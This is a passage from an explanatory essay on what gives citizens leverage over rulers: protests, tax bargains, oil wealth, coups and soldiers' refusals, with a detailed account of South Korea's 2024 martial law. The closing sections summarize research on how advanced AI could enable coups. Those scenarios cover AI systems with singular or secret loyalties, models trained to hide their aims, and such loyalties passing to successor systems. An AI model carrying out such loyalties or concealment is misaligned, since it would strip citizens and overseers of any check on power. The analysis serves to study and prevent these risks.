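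People would still learn from protests if work were automated. If half a million people gather in a capital where everyone thought the opposition was tiny, the ruler learns that many people are angry, and the protesters learn that they aren't alone. Protesters also show how strongly they feel by what they sacrifice or risk. A striker who gives up a month's pay is more convincing than someone who marches for an hour. People without jobs can't give up pay, but they can still risk arrest or injury. Online organizing has already made crowds easier to gather, which may be why a large march now alarms governments less.

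A ruler who knows that people are angry has a reason to concede only if their anger could lead to something the ruler wants to avoid. The Swing rioters had no votes, but voters saw the riots and may have changed their minds. Today a crowd might persuade voters to remove a government, electricity workers to strike or soldiers to disobey. If none of these groups could hurt the ruler, the ruler could learn exactly how unpopular a policy was and keep it anyway.

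A revolt could remain a threat even if nobody had a job. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor compare their current income with what they could seize in a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that skills are harder to seize than some other assets. An economy that ran on machines instead of skilled workers might therefore be a more valuable prize, unless its owners could disable the machines remotely. But the model assumes that every attempted revolution succeeds, and a ruler whose security forces didn't depend on human soldiers would have much less reason to fear one.

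## Taxation and governments that need their citizens' money

A strike reduces tax revenue as well as output, but people can also withhold revenue directly. They can hide income, move it abroad, work less or refuse to pay. A government that needs their money therefore has a reason to offer them something in return.

### The fiscal bargain

In a fiscal bargain, a ruler gives taxpayers public services or a say in government, and in return they pay with less resistance. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien modeled this exchange in 1985. In their account, taxpayers can demand more if they can easily keep the ruler from taxing their wealth.

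Suppose a ruler demands 20 coins each from a landowner and a merchant. The landowner can't move the land, so he pays 20 regardless. The merchant can hide half of his goods, so the ruler collects only 10 from him unless he gets a say over spending and agrees to declare everything. The ruler therefore gains 10 coins by giving the merchant a say, but nothing by giving the landowner one. This bargain favors people with mobile wealth, even if they are few and not in need.

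Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to England after 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary and barred the crown from levying taxes without its consent. In their account, Parliament then gave the crown enough revenue in exchange for more say in government. Its control over money also made the crown's promises more believable, much as the vote does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But Parliament represented a propertied minority. Some historians of taxation also reject the idea of a contract. Deborah Boucoyannis, for example, emphasizes that rulers collected taxes by coercion.

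Taxation could give citizens influence by raising two terms in the decision rule. A government that depends on taxes loses more when people withhold them, which raises *L*. People who pay taxes may also watch the government more closely and be more willing to act against it, which raises *p*. Either effect could occur without the other. Citizens of a rich state might ask where their money went even if the tax was small and the state didn't need it, while a poor state could depend on a sales tax that few shoppers noticed.

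### A tax campaign in Congo

Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested whether taxing people makes them more politically active. The experiment took place in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the national government redrew the provinces, and the provincial government in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory. Its finance minister said revenue fell by 40 percent. The governor turned to a property tax that the province had barely tried to collect.

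In 2016 tax collectors went door to door in 253 randomly chosen neighborhoods. They wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked the owner to pay the tax. Most owners owed about $2, roughly what a median household earned in a day. The other 178 neighborhoods were due to receive the campaign later. Violence prevented the final survey in one district, so the main comparison covers 356 neighborhoods.

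The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. It also made people about 5 percentage points (31 percent) more likely to attend a town hall meeting with officials or to put a written evaluation of the government in a box downtown. These activities cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. The effect was measured an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and showed no sign of fading.

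In the taxed neighborhoods, people who paid were no more likely to participate than those who didn't, which counts against the idea that paying makes people feel entitled to a voice. People the collectors had registered were more likely to participate. At the meetings, many demanded better services or more inclusive politics before they would pay. One complained about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

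That sounds like bargaining, but some of the people who took part had already paid and could no longer threaten to withhold the money. People in the taxed neighborhoods also came to believe that the government collected more money and lost less of it to theft, so they may have thought it more worthwhile to make demands. Weigel considers bargaining the better explanation but finds some evidence for both.

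The experiment measured whether citizens made demands but not whether they got what they asked for. The new revenue was just under 5 percent of the province's total, so the government could have survived without it. Men also made up 75 percent of town hall attendees, according to ICTD, a research center on taxation in developing countries.

Under a fiscal bargain, people should also pay more tax once they have a say. In Sierra Leone, researchers let citizens discuss local budgets in digital town halls. IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* reports that tax compliance rose only among supporters of the incumbent government. If that pattern is common, rulers have little financial reason to give their opponents a say.

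### How local governments spend taxes and windfalls

If taxation makes governments more accountable, they should spend tax revenue better than other revenue. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared property tax revenue with oil royalties in Colombian municipalities. A national agency periodically reassesses property values, which raises local tax revenue at times mayors can barely influence. Oil royalties rise and fall with the world oil price.

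An increase in property tax revenue improved school enrollment and water quality, and made it more likely that all poor residents had subsidized health insurance. The effects of an equal increase in oil royalties were close to zero, and at most a tenth as large, even though the law required municipalities to spend royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets. Municipalities could spend most of their property tax as they liked.

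Higher royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute mayors, find them guilty and remove them from office. Property tax revenue seemed to make these outcomes less likely and protests about public services more common, but Martínez could not statistically distinguish its effects on prosecutions and protests from those of royalties. Colombian mayors couldn't run for reelection, so their own fear of losing the next election can't explain the better services.

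Gadenne (2016), in *Tax Me, But Spend Wisely?*, found similar results in Brazil, where a program helped municipalities collect their own taxes. The extra revenue increased the supply of municipal school facilities by 4 to 5 percent and slightly improved their quality. Federal grants of the same size had no effect, even though municipalities were equally free to decide how to spend them. The program and the grant rules mostly affected different municipalities, but the results were the same in the small group affected by both.

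Taxes and grants had more similar effects in places with a local radio station. One explanation is that people know when their taxes go up but don't hear about a federal grant unless somebody tells them. If so, publicity could replace some of the monitoring that taxation encourages.

Norway doesn't fit the pattern. Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, measured how much care, schooling and other services municipalities delivered for each krone they spent. Some municipalities earn a lot from hydropower because they happen to have steep rivers and heavy rain. Municipalities with more revenue were less efficient, but hydropower revenue reduced efficiency no more than revenue from other sources, including taxes. Borge and colleagues consider this comparison less convincing than their finding about total revenue.

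They also question why citizens would mind less when a politician wastes oil money, since a dollar of it could have paid for the same clinic as a dollar of tax. The Brazilian results suggest one answer, which is that citizens may not know about the oil money. Another is that people can refuse to pay the tax next year but cannot withhold the oil. These differences may not matter much between Norwegian municipalities, where the central government sets most local tax rates and citizens are relatively well informed.

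### Oil and autocracy

A rentier state gets its income mainly from sources such as oil, so it has little need to tax its citizens' work. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of country-level research, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some types of corruption.

But countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. To avoid this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no evidence that oil and minerals held back democracy. When they examined 53 resource-reliant countries individually, greater resource wealth appeared to go with less democracy in only eight. It went with more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26.

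In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and argued that the individual comparisons lacked a control group. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while the scores of similar states without oil rise from 20 to 50. The oil state seems unharmed by oil when compared with its own past, but it has fallen 20 points behind the other states. The real data show a gap of this kind, which widened from around 1980.

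They also objected that most of the period was uninformative. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person, in today's terms, before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

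From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Andersen and Ross believe that oil money helped autocrats survive the wave of democratization in the 1980s and 1990s, but acknowledge that they can't prove nationalization was the cause.

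The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the effect began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Still, the reply explains why the two sides disagreed, and it makes the case for a recent oil curse stronger than the case against one. It also suggests that oil in the ground matters less than who collects the profits.

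### Why Norway and Botswana escaped

Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done well. When Norway discovered oil in the late 1960s, it was already a stable democracy with working courts, an active press and little corruption. It now has a public investment fund worth over $300,000 per citizen. Botswana discovered large diamond deposits in 1967, a year after independence. It was much poorer than Norway, but had an elected government and a tradition of public assemblies where people could criticize their chiefs.

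These countries suggest that institutions can preserve accountability if they are in place before the money arrives. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and economic power, cites broader evidence from Masi and Ricciuti that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway also never stopped needing its taxpayers, since oil supplies only about 30 percent of state revenue. Its good institutions may have survived partly for that reason. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that institutions explain their different outcomes.

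Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match, since both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that oil-rich rulers share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. So a ruler who doesn't need taxes may still need to keep the public calm, as long as the public could do some harm.

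### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could turn ordinary countries into something like rentier states, a problem they call the intelligence curse. Governments build schools, roads and courts partly because these make people more productive and so increase tax revenue. If AI did the work instead, the revenue would come from AI companies, data centers and the businesses that supply them. Spending on people would no longer pay for itself, and citizens would have less money and less to bargain with.

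Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to run its ministries and army, whereas AI and robots might replace them too. They also don't think the threat of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, because a government with advanced AI could detect most plots and use drones against an uprising.

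Taxpayers' threat to withhold taxes weakens as a government relies less on them. Suppose a government has revenue of 1,000, and the share from taxes on wages and household spending falls from 85 to 20 percent. If people withhold a tenth of those taxes, the government loses 85 before the change and 20 after it.

| | Mostly funded by households | Mostly funded by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and household spending | 850 | 200 |
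| Taxes on AI firms and other revenue | 150 | 800 |
| Loss from a 10 percent boycott | 85 | 20 |
| Loss as a share of all revenue | 8.5% | 2% |

If giving in would cost the government 10, then under the decision rule it concedes to the first boycott threat when the chance of a boycott is above about 12 percent. In the second case, the chance must be above 50 percent. People would then have to withhold 42.5 percent of their taxes, instead of 10 percent, to do as much damage as in the first case. Employers and shops collect many of these taxes, so people already can't easily withhold them.

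The companies would gain the leverage that households lost. If four AI firms paid equal shares of the remaining 800, any one could withhold 200, as much as all the country's households combined.

Tax rates can't fully make up for a smaller role for labor. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, present a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labor, as a share of national output:

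(1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labor base shrinks in response to taxes. If capital receives 40 percent of income and ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent of output. If ε rises to 1 because people become more willing to work less or hide their earnings, the maximum falls to 37.5 percent. But if capital receives 90 percent of income, the same change lowers the maximum only from 9.5 to 9.1 percent. The government can then raise little from labor taxes, so it has little to fear from people who avoid them.

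No large economy is near this point. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when budgets look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo, which get about 30, 75 and 33 percent of their revenue from resources. But Norway's government still answers to its citizens, so the share alone isn't enough to judge whether a government is accountable.

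### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

AI income may be easier to move than oil. A government can send inspectors to an oil field, but AI firms can transfer ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries and report the profits there. Irwin and colleagues warn that these transfers could cause fiscal crises just as revenue from taxes on wages is shrinking. A government that fails to tax AI profits would still need its citizens' money, but they might have little income left to tax.

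Owners who can move their wealth have leverage in a fiscal bargain, so governments might compete to offer AI companies low taxes and favorable laws. The companies would then have the kind of leverage the merchant had, and most citizens would have less than the landowner, who at least had something to tax. However, data centers are expensive to move, and the host country can tax them or cut off their electricity.

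AI companies also need customers, chips and power. An oil state can sell to foreigners and ignore its own people's purchasing power, but a company that sells AI services to households loses revenue if those households become poor. Drago and Laine reply that companies and states could increasingly trade with each other instead, buying goods such as robots, energy and computing power. Citizens would keep some leverage as consumers only if their spending remained a substantial share of AI companies' revenue.

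The money could also go to citizens by right. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But such a right can be fragile. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Drago and Laine add that a country that spends its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind rivals that reinvest it.

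Even a secure income doesn't give people a say in other decisions. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, described a future in which candidates win elections by promising the best state handouts. In that future, voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

### Token taxes and public stakes in AI companies

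Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model reads and produces. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax rate is 10 percent, the AI company owes the government 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the AI collects the tax, so the company can't avoid it by moving profits abroad. Countries without their own AI companies or data centers could also raise money this way.

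Companies might underreport the number of tokens to avoid the tax. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that the cloud providers that run the models check the reported number from outside. If that failed, the providers would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system itself. People who run a model on their own computers would be harder to tax, and Irwin and colleagues list this as a problem for further research.

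The token tax would apply to final consumers and exempt AI services that businesses buy from each other. The exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it could leave much of the AI use in an automated economy untaxed. Taxing consumers would also give the government some reason to care whether households can afford AI. That reason is weaker if households live on government payments, because a state that pays someone 100 and gets 10 back in token tax would save 90 by stopping the payment.

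A token tax might also do little to make citizens monitor the government. In Kananga, a collector came to the door, whereas a token tax would be a small part of a subscription's price. ICTD cites research suggesting that indirect taxes, which people pay through higher prices, do less to increase participation. Listing the tax separately on every bill might help.

The public could also own part of the companies. In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, including chipmakers. The aim is to make annual payments to every American, according to Felix Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026). Shares can also give the government votes and some control over a company, but the income from them makes the government more dependent on the company's profits.

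Suppose an AI company earns 100 in profit, and a new privacy rule would reduce this to 80. A government that taxes profits at 20 percent and has no stake in the company would lose 4 by imposing the rule. If it also owned half the company and received half of the after-tax profit, it would lose 12 in total. Citizens who received the money as a dividend would lose too, so they might oppose the rule even if it protected them. Token taxes create a similar conflict, because the government loses revenue whenever it restricts the use of AI.

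One way to reduce this conflict is to pay the AI income to citizens first and make the government tax some of it back. Officials would then have to ask people for money, and the Kananga experiment suggests that people who are asked to pay taxes become more likely to make demands of the government. But if the government could change the law and keep the AI income for itself, it would need its citizens' money only until it chose to do so.

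## Soldiers, police and insiders who can refuse orders

Rulers who face a hostile crowd need soldiers or police to clear it. They also need officials to pass on their orders, and allies in the party, the army or the family who won't back a rival. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak a plan or change sides. They have unusual leverage because rulers rely on them to defeat every other threat, including strikes and tax revolts.

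Even a small doubt about their obedience can change what a ruler does. In the earlier example of repression, the ruler preferred a crackdown, with an expected loss of 7, to a concession, with a loss of 10, on the assumption that the police would obey. If the police might refuse, and a refusal would bring the ruler down at a loss of 100, the choice can change. With a 95 percent chance of obedience, the expected loss from a crackdown rises to about 12, and the ruler concedes. The ruler does better by cracking down only if he is at least about 97 percent sure the police will obey.

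### How autocrats lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik classified how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Insiders from the government, army or security services removed more than six times as many leaders as popular uprisings did.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
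| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The count excludes leaders who died naturally in office or left under constitutional rules. It also assigns each leader's fall to a single category, although insiders and crowds often act together. In Egypt in 2011, huge crowds protested for 18 days before the generals forced President Hosni Mubarak out, and it's doubtful that either group alone would have removed him.

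Insiders usually remove a leader through a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is mainly a problem of coordination, so the side with more guns or more support among soldiers does not necessarily win. Soldiers rarely want to fight each other, and an officer who backs the losing side risks prison or death, so each unit tries to back the side it expects to win. An officer who despises the president but thinks the plotters have a 30 percent chance of success will probably stay loyal. If he comes to believe that most of the army has joined them, he will probably join too.

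This is how a few battalions can take over a country with a much larger army, and it helps explain why rank matters. In Singh's data on coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about two-thirds of those led by the most senior officers succeeded, compared with less than a third of those from the lowest ranks. A general can present the outcome to other commanders as settled, while a sergeant first has to convince people that anyone will follow.

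A coup can also fail because soldiers expect each other to oppose it. When officers seized Spain's parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the army to uphold the constitution. Wavering commanders could then assume that others would obey him, and the coup collapsed the next day. Forethought similarly argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

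### When security forces abandon a ruler

Soldiers face the same choice during an uprising. Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024 after the army's commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. In the Arab uprisings of 2011, the armies of Tunisia and Egypt declined to save their presidents, and both presidents fell within weeks. In Bahrain the security forces stayed loyal and crushed the protests. In Syria enough units stayed loyal for President Bashar al-Assad to fight a civil war and remain in power until 2024.

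Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded far more often when members of the security forces defected. Part of this correlation probably arises because soldiers are more willing to desert a ruler who already seems likely to fall. Defection also doesn't guarantee that the protesters get what they wanted. In Madagascar in 2025, an army unit that sided with the protesters helped bring down the president, and its colonel took his place.

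A refusal may achieve nothing if the ruler can find someone else who will obey. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the 38th took part in the killings that June.

### How rulers guard against their own forces

Some rulers guard against their own forces turning on them by creating rival forces that watch each other. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a National Guard separate from its army. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had armed forces outside the regular military's command. But creating a new rival force made a coup attempt more likely over the following year, because officers resented the competition.

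Other rulers recruit from groups that would suffer if the regime fell. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy governs a country with a Shia majority and staffs its security forces mostly with Sunnis, including many foreigners. Assad filled key posts with members of his own Alawite minority. These soldiers also had less in common with the protesters.

A ruler can also purge officers whose loyalty is in doubt, but this tends to weaken the army. Stalin's purge of the Red Army, which began in 1937, killed three of its five marshals. The army then struggled against much smaller Finnish forces in the winter of 1939–40. Rulers who rely on human armies therefore often have to choose between a force that can fight well and one that won't overthrow them.

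### South Korea on December 3, 2024

A seizure of power nearly succeeded in South Korea in 2024, and court records and testimony show in detail how people responded to their orders. At about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralyzing the government. The decree that followed banned the activities of political parties and of the Assembly itself. But under the constitution, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members could require him to lift martial law, so the outcome depended heavily on whether 151 of them could reach the chamber and vote.

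The Constitutional Court's ruling, given in English in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), describes what Yoon ordered. He called the national police chief six times, and the police blocked access to the Assembly. He said too few lawmakers had arrived yet for a vote and ordered the Army Special Warfare Command and others to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside." His defense minister told military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders. Other troops went to the National Election Commission to inspect its computers because Yoon suspected electoral fraud.

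These orders needed many people. Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration* cites an officer's testimony that Yoon wanted four soldiers to drag out each lawmaker. At that rate, simultaneously removing all 190 lawmakers who eventually voted would have taken 760 soldiers, though the troops only had to keep the number in the chamber below 151. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that at least 280 special forces troops had arrived by helicopter by 11:40 p.m.

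Several officers slowed the troops down. The helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace, and he refused three times because he could not get a clear explanation of their purpose. They arrived more than an hour after the declaration of martial law, according to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who had been ordered to bring out the lawmakers, told troops to wait before crossing the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reports that a general told reporters he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out because the order was clearly illegal.

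Soldiers at the election commission passed the time eating instant noodles in a nearby convenience store. A lawmaker quoted in The Korea Times (2024) credited their passive resistance with keeping the servers in the building. But they did not refuse everything. The Constitutional Court found that troops had taken the phones of staff on duty and recorded the computer systems.

During the delay, some lawmakers climbed over walls to get past the police, while aides built barricades and citizens blocked soldiers with their bodies. One group surrounded an armored vehicle until police cleared a path for it. Soldiers smashed windows to get into the building but refrained from violence against the crowd. At 1:02 a.m. the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. The troops withdrew, and the government lifted the decree about six hours after Yoon announced it.

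Martial law could have continued despite the vote. The officer who described the order to drag out lawmakers also testified that Yoon had wanted the troops to keep trying even after the vote, and had talked of declaring martial law two or three more times. *Testing Democratic Resilience* recounts that a South Korean president ignored a similar resolution in 1952. In 2024, however, soldiers, police and officials accepted the vote.

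The reasons they hesitated are less certain. A former senior officer told The Korea Daily that the troops had received orders without a clear plan or purpose, which young soldiers were unlikely to respect. The troops may also have remembered that South Korea had prosecuted the leaders of earlier coups. In May 1980, by contrast, special forces paratroopers helped crush an uprising in the city of Gwangju, where the army killed more than 160 civilians by the official count.

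The Constitutional Court concluded that the Assembly could vote in time only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The Diplomat (2025) emphasizes disobedience in the lower ranks, while Kwak Nohyun (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, adds the speed of the opposition lawmakers and their support from other parties. We can't tell from a single night whether any one of these factors would have been enough. Much of the evidence about refusals comes from people with reason to describe slow or confused obedience as resistance.

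### What the courts decided

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had illegally used troops and police to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and establish unchecked rule, according to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). Both sides appealed, and the prosecutors asked for the death penalty. The appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027.

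In July 2026 the Supreme Court issued the first final verdict against Yoon, upholding a seven-year sentence partly for using presidential guards to resist arrest. The guards had blocked investigators on January 3, 2025, but most stood aside when the investigators returned on January 15. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court cut another of Yoon's sentences from 30 to 23 years. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response that could justify martial law.

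The courts have also had to decide how responsible the people around him were. In November 2026 the Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, because it did not accept that his conduct before the declaration was criminal. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the court still counted his later actions, such as pressing ministers to sign the decree, as participation in the insurrection.

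The former police chief testified that he decided on the night not to carry out the order to arrest lawmakers (Financial News, 2025), but his officers had blocked the Assembly. In his final statement to the appeals court, he said he deeply regretted not actively opposing the orders (Yoon Min-sik, *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection*, 2026).

Colonel Cho's case is the hardest to fit into accounts that divide the people involved that night into heroes and villains. The new president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly encouraged him in March 2026. *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief* (Yu, 2026) reports that by June Cho faced insurrection charges for relaying the order to deploy troops. Prosecutors later indicted him and, according to The Asia Business Daily, argued that his conduct did not amount to refusing orders.

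These prosecutions give officers a stronger reason to disobey next time, since obedience can lead to prison. If the courts convict Cho, officers may also conclude that stalling offers little protection and that they should refuse openly and at once. Open refusal is riskier if the coup succeeds, but other units learn of it sooner.

### Mass armies and the vote

Governments have also needed ordinary people to fight foreign wars, and some scholars think this helped citizens win political rights. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railroads let governments move and supply much larger armies in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made such armies less useful.

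In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni offer a theory of how mass armies could lead to democracy. A ruling elite needs its conscripts to fight hard, so it may promise them a share of the country's wealth after the war. But the elite will then have little reason to keep its promise. Giving the conscripts the vote makes the promise credible, much as extending the vote does in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of revolution.

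In this theory, the elite is most likely to extend the vote when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is slight, the elite needs little from ordinary soldiers and offers them nothing. If it is very severe, soldiers can trust the elite to keep paying them because it will need them again, so it has less reason to offer them the vote.

Some reforms fit this idea. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or older who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for the war in Vietnam. Ancient Athens depended on poorer citizens to row its warships and also let them vote.

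The link between military service and political rights has many exceptions. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany raised enormous conscript armies without allowing free elections. Black Americans fought in both world wars while Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting. Britain extended the vote three times in the nineteenth century without conscription, and many democracies have ended the draft without becoming less democratic. Military service may sometimes help people win rights, but people can also win and keep them without it.

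### How many people an order needs

Automation could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. If *n* people must all comply with an order, and each refuses independently with probability *r*, the chance that the order succeeds is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each person independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop an order, then an order that needs 100 people has a 0.6 percent chance of success. A ruler who replaced 97 of them with obedient machines would raise that chance to 86 percent.

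Few orders need everyone to comply, though. If a commander sends 100 soldiers to clear a square and five refuse, the other 95 can usually do it. The next table therefore includes an order that succeeds if at least 80 of 100 people comply.

| Chance that each person refuses | All 3 must comply | All 100 must comply | At least 80 of 100 must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 0.6% | Almost 100% |
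| 10% | 73% | Less than 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 51% | Less than 0.01% | 56% |
| 30% | 34% | Less than 0.01% | 2% |

When refusals are rare, the large force with people to spare is more reliable than the three specialists. But at a 30 percent chance of refusal, the large force almost always fails, while the three specialists still succeed a third of the time. A ruler therefore gains most from needing fewer people when many would refuse the order.

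Real refusals are also correlated. Soldiers in one unit have similar training, hear the same news and watch each other, so one who lowers his weapon makes it easier for the next to do the same. At the extreme, if everyone always made the same choice and there were a 5 percent chance that they all refused, an order would succeed 95 percent of the time whether it needed 3 people or 100. Nobody knows the numbers for a real army, so the formula can't predict whether a coup would succeed. South Korea's troops fell between the extremes, since some refused, many stalled and others broke windows to get in.

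### What AI could change

In an April 2025 Forethought paper, Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take power, even in an established democracy. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can replace soldiers. These capabilities were far beyond AI at the time, and no coup of this kind has happened.

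The simplest danger is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group instead of an institution or the law. Davidson and colleagues imagine a military under pressure to deploy robots quickly because of tension with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't specify which comes first. If the head of state gives an illegal order, some robots may obey it.

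In the earlier example of a ruler deciding on a crackdown, this would make the chance of obedience 100 percent, so the ruler would choose force over concessions. The ruler would also no longer have to choose between a capable army and a safe one, because a machine could fight well without ambitions of its own. After taking power, the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped. Rulers would no longer have to fear insiders, who removed two-thirds of the autocrats in Svolik's count, but they might have to fear whoever maintained or could reprogram the machines.

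An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it. In experiments, researchers have already trained AI models to hide their aims, but in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues worry that it will become harder to find, especially if the leading company's AI is far better than its auditors' AI. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a secret loyalty could also pass from one generation to the next with few people able to notice.

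The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. A leader with this advantage might not need an automated army, because the AI could help find legal loopholes, plan a propaganda campaign or identify opponents. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as training costs rise and companies or governments restrict their most dangerous systems. They think rival groups with similar AI could keep each other in check.

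Exclusive control of advanced AI could also affect the expectations that decide coups in Singh's account. If most officers relied on one AI system for advice, whoever controlled it could tell them all that a coup had already succeeded. During Spain's 1981 coup attempt, by contrast, commanders heard from the king himself, whom they recognized and could telephone. Officers with several independent sources of advice would be harder to mislead.

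Forethought argues that even a partly automated army would be dangerous if the human units stayed out, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. But the human units might resist, and coup plotters would have to persuade them that resistance was hopeless.

### Why machines may not make a ruler safe

Autonomous forces would still need electricity, spare parts, repairs and software updates, and any people who supplied them could refuse to. But a refusal would take effect slowly. The South Korean Assembly voted to lift martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it, whereas a freshly serviced drone might operate for days or weeks before it needed a technician. Refusing to repair machines would therefore be more useful against a regime that had to hold a hostile country for years than against a coup in progress. It would also be less effective if robots took over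 the repairs.

The comparison can also be too generous to human soldiers, who often obey terrible orders. The historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that was ordered to kill Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel able to take part, which gave them an unusually safe opportunity to refuse. Of almost 500 men, only about a dozen accepted at first. Others dropped out during the day, but enough stayed to shoot about 1,500 people.

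An AI system that reliably refused unlawful orders could be a stronger check than a frightened conscript, because it would have no career to lose and no family for the ruler to threaten, and every copy could refuse at once. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but military systems in 2025 left legal judgments to their human operators. Commanders may be reluctant to change this, since a system that wrongly refused an order in wartime could lead to deaths.

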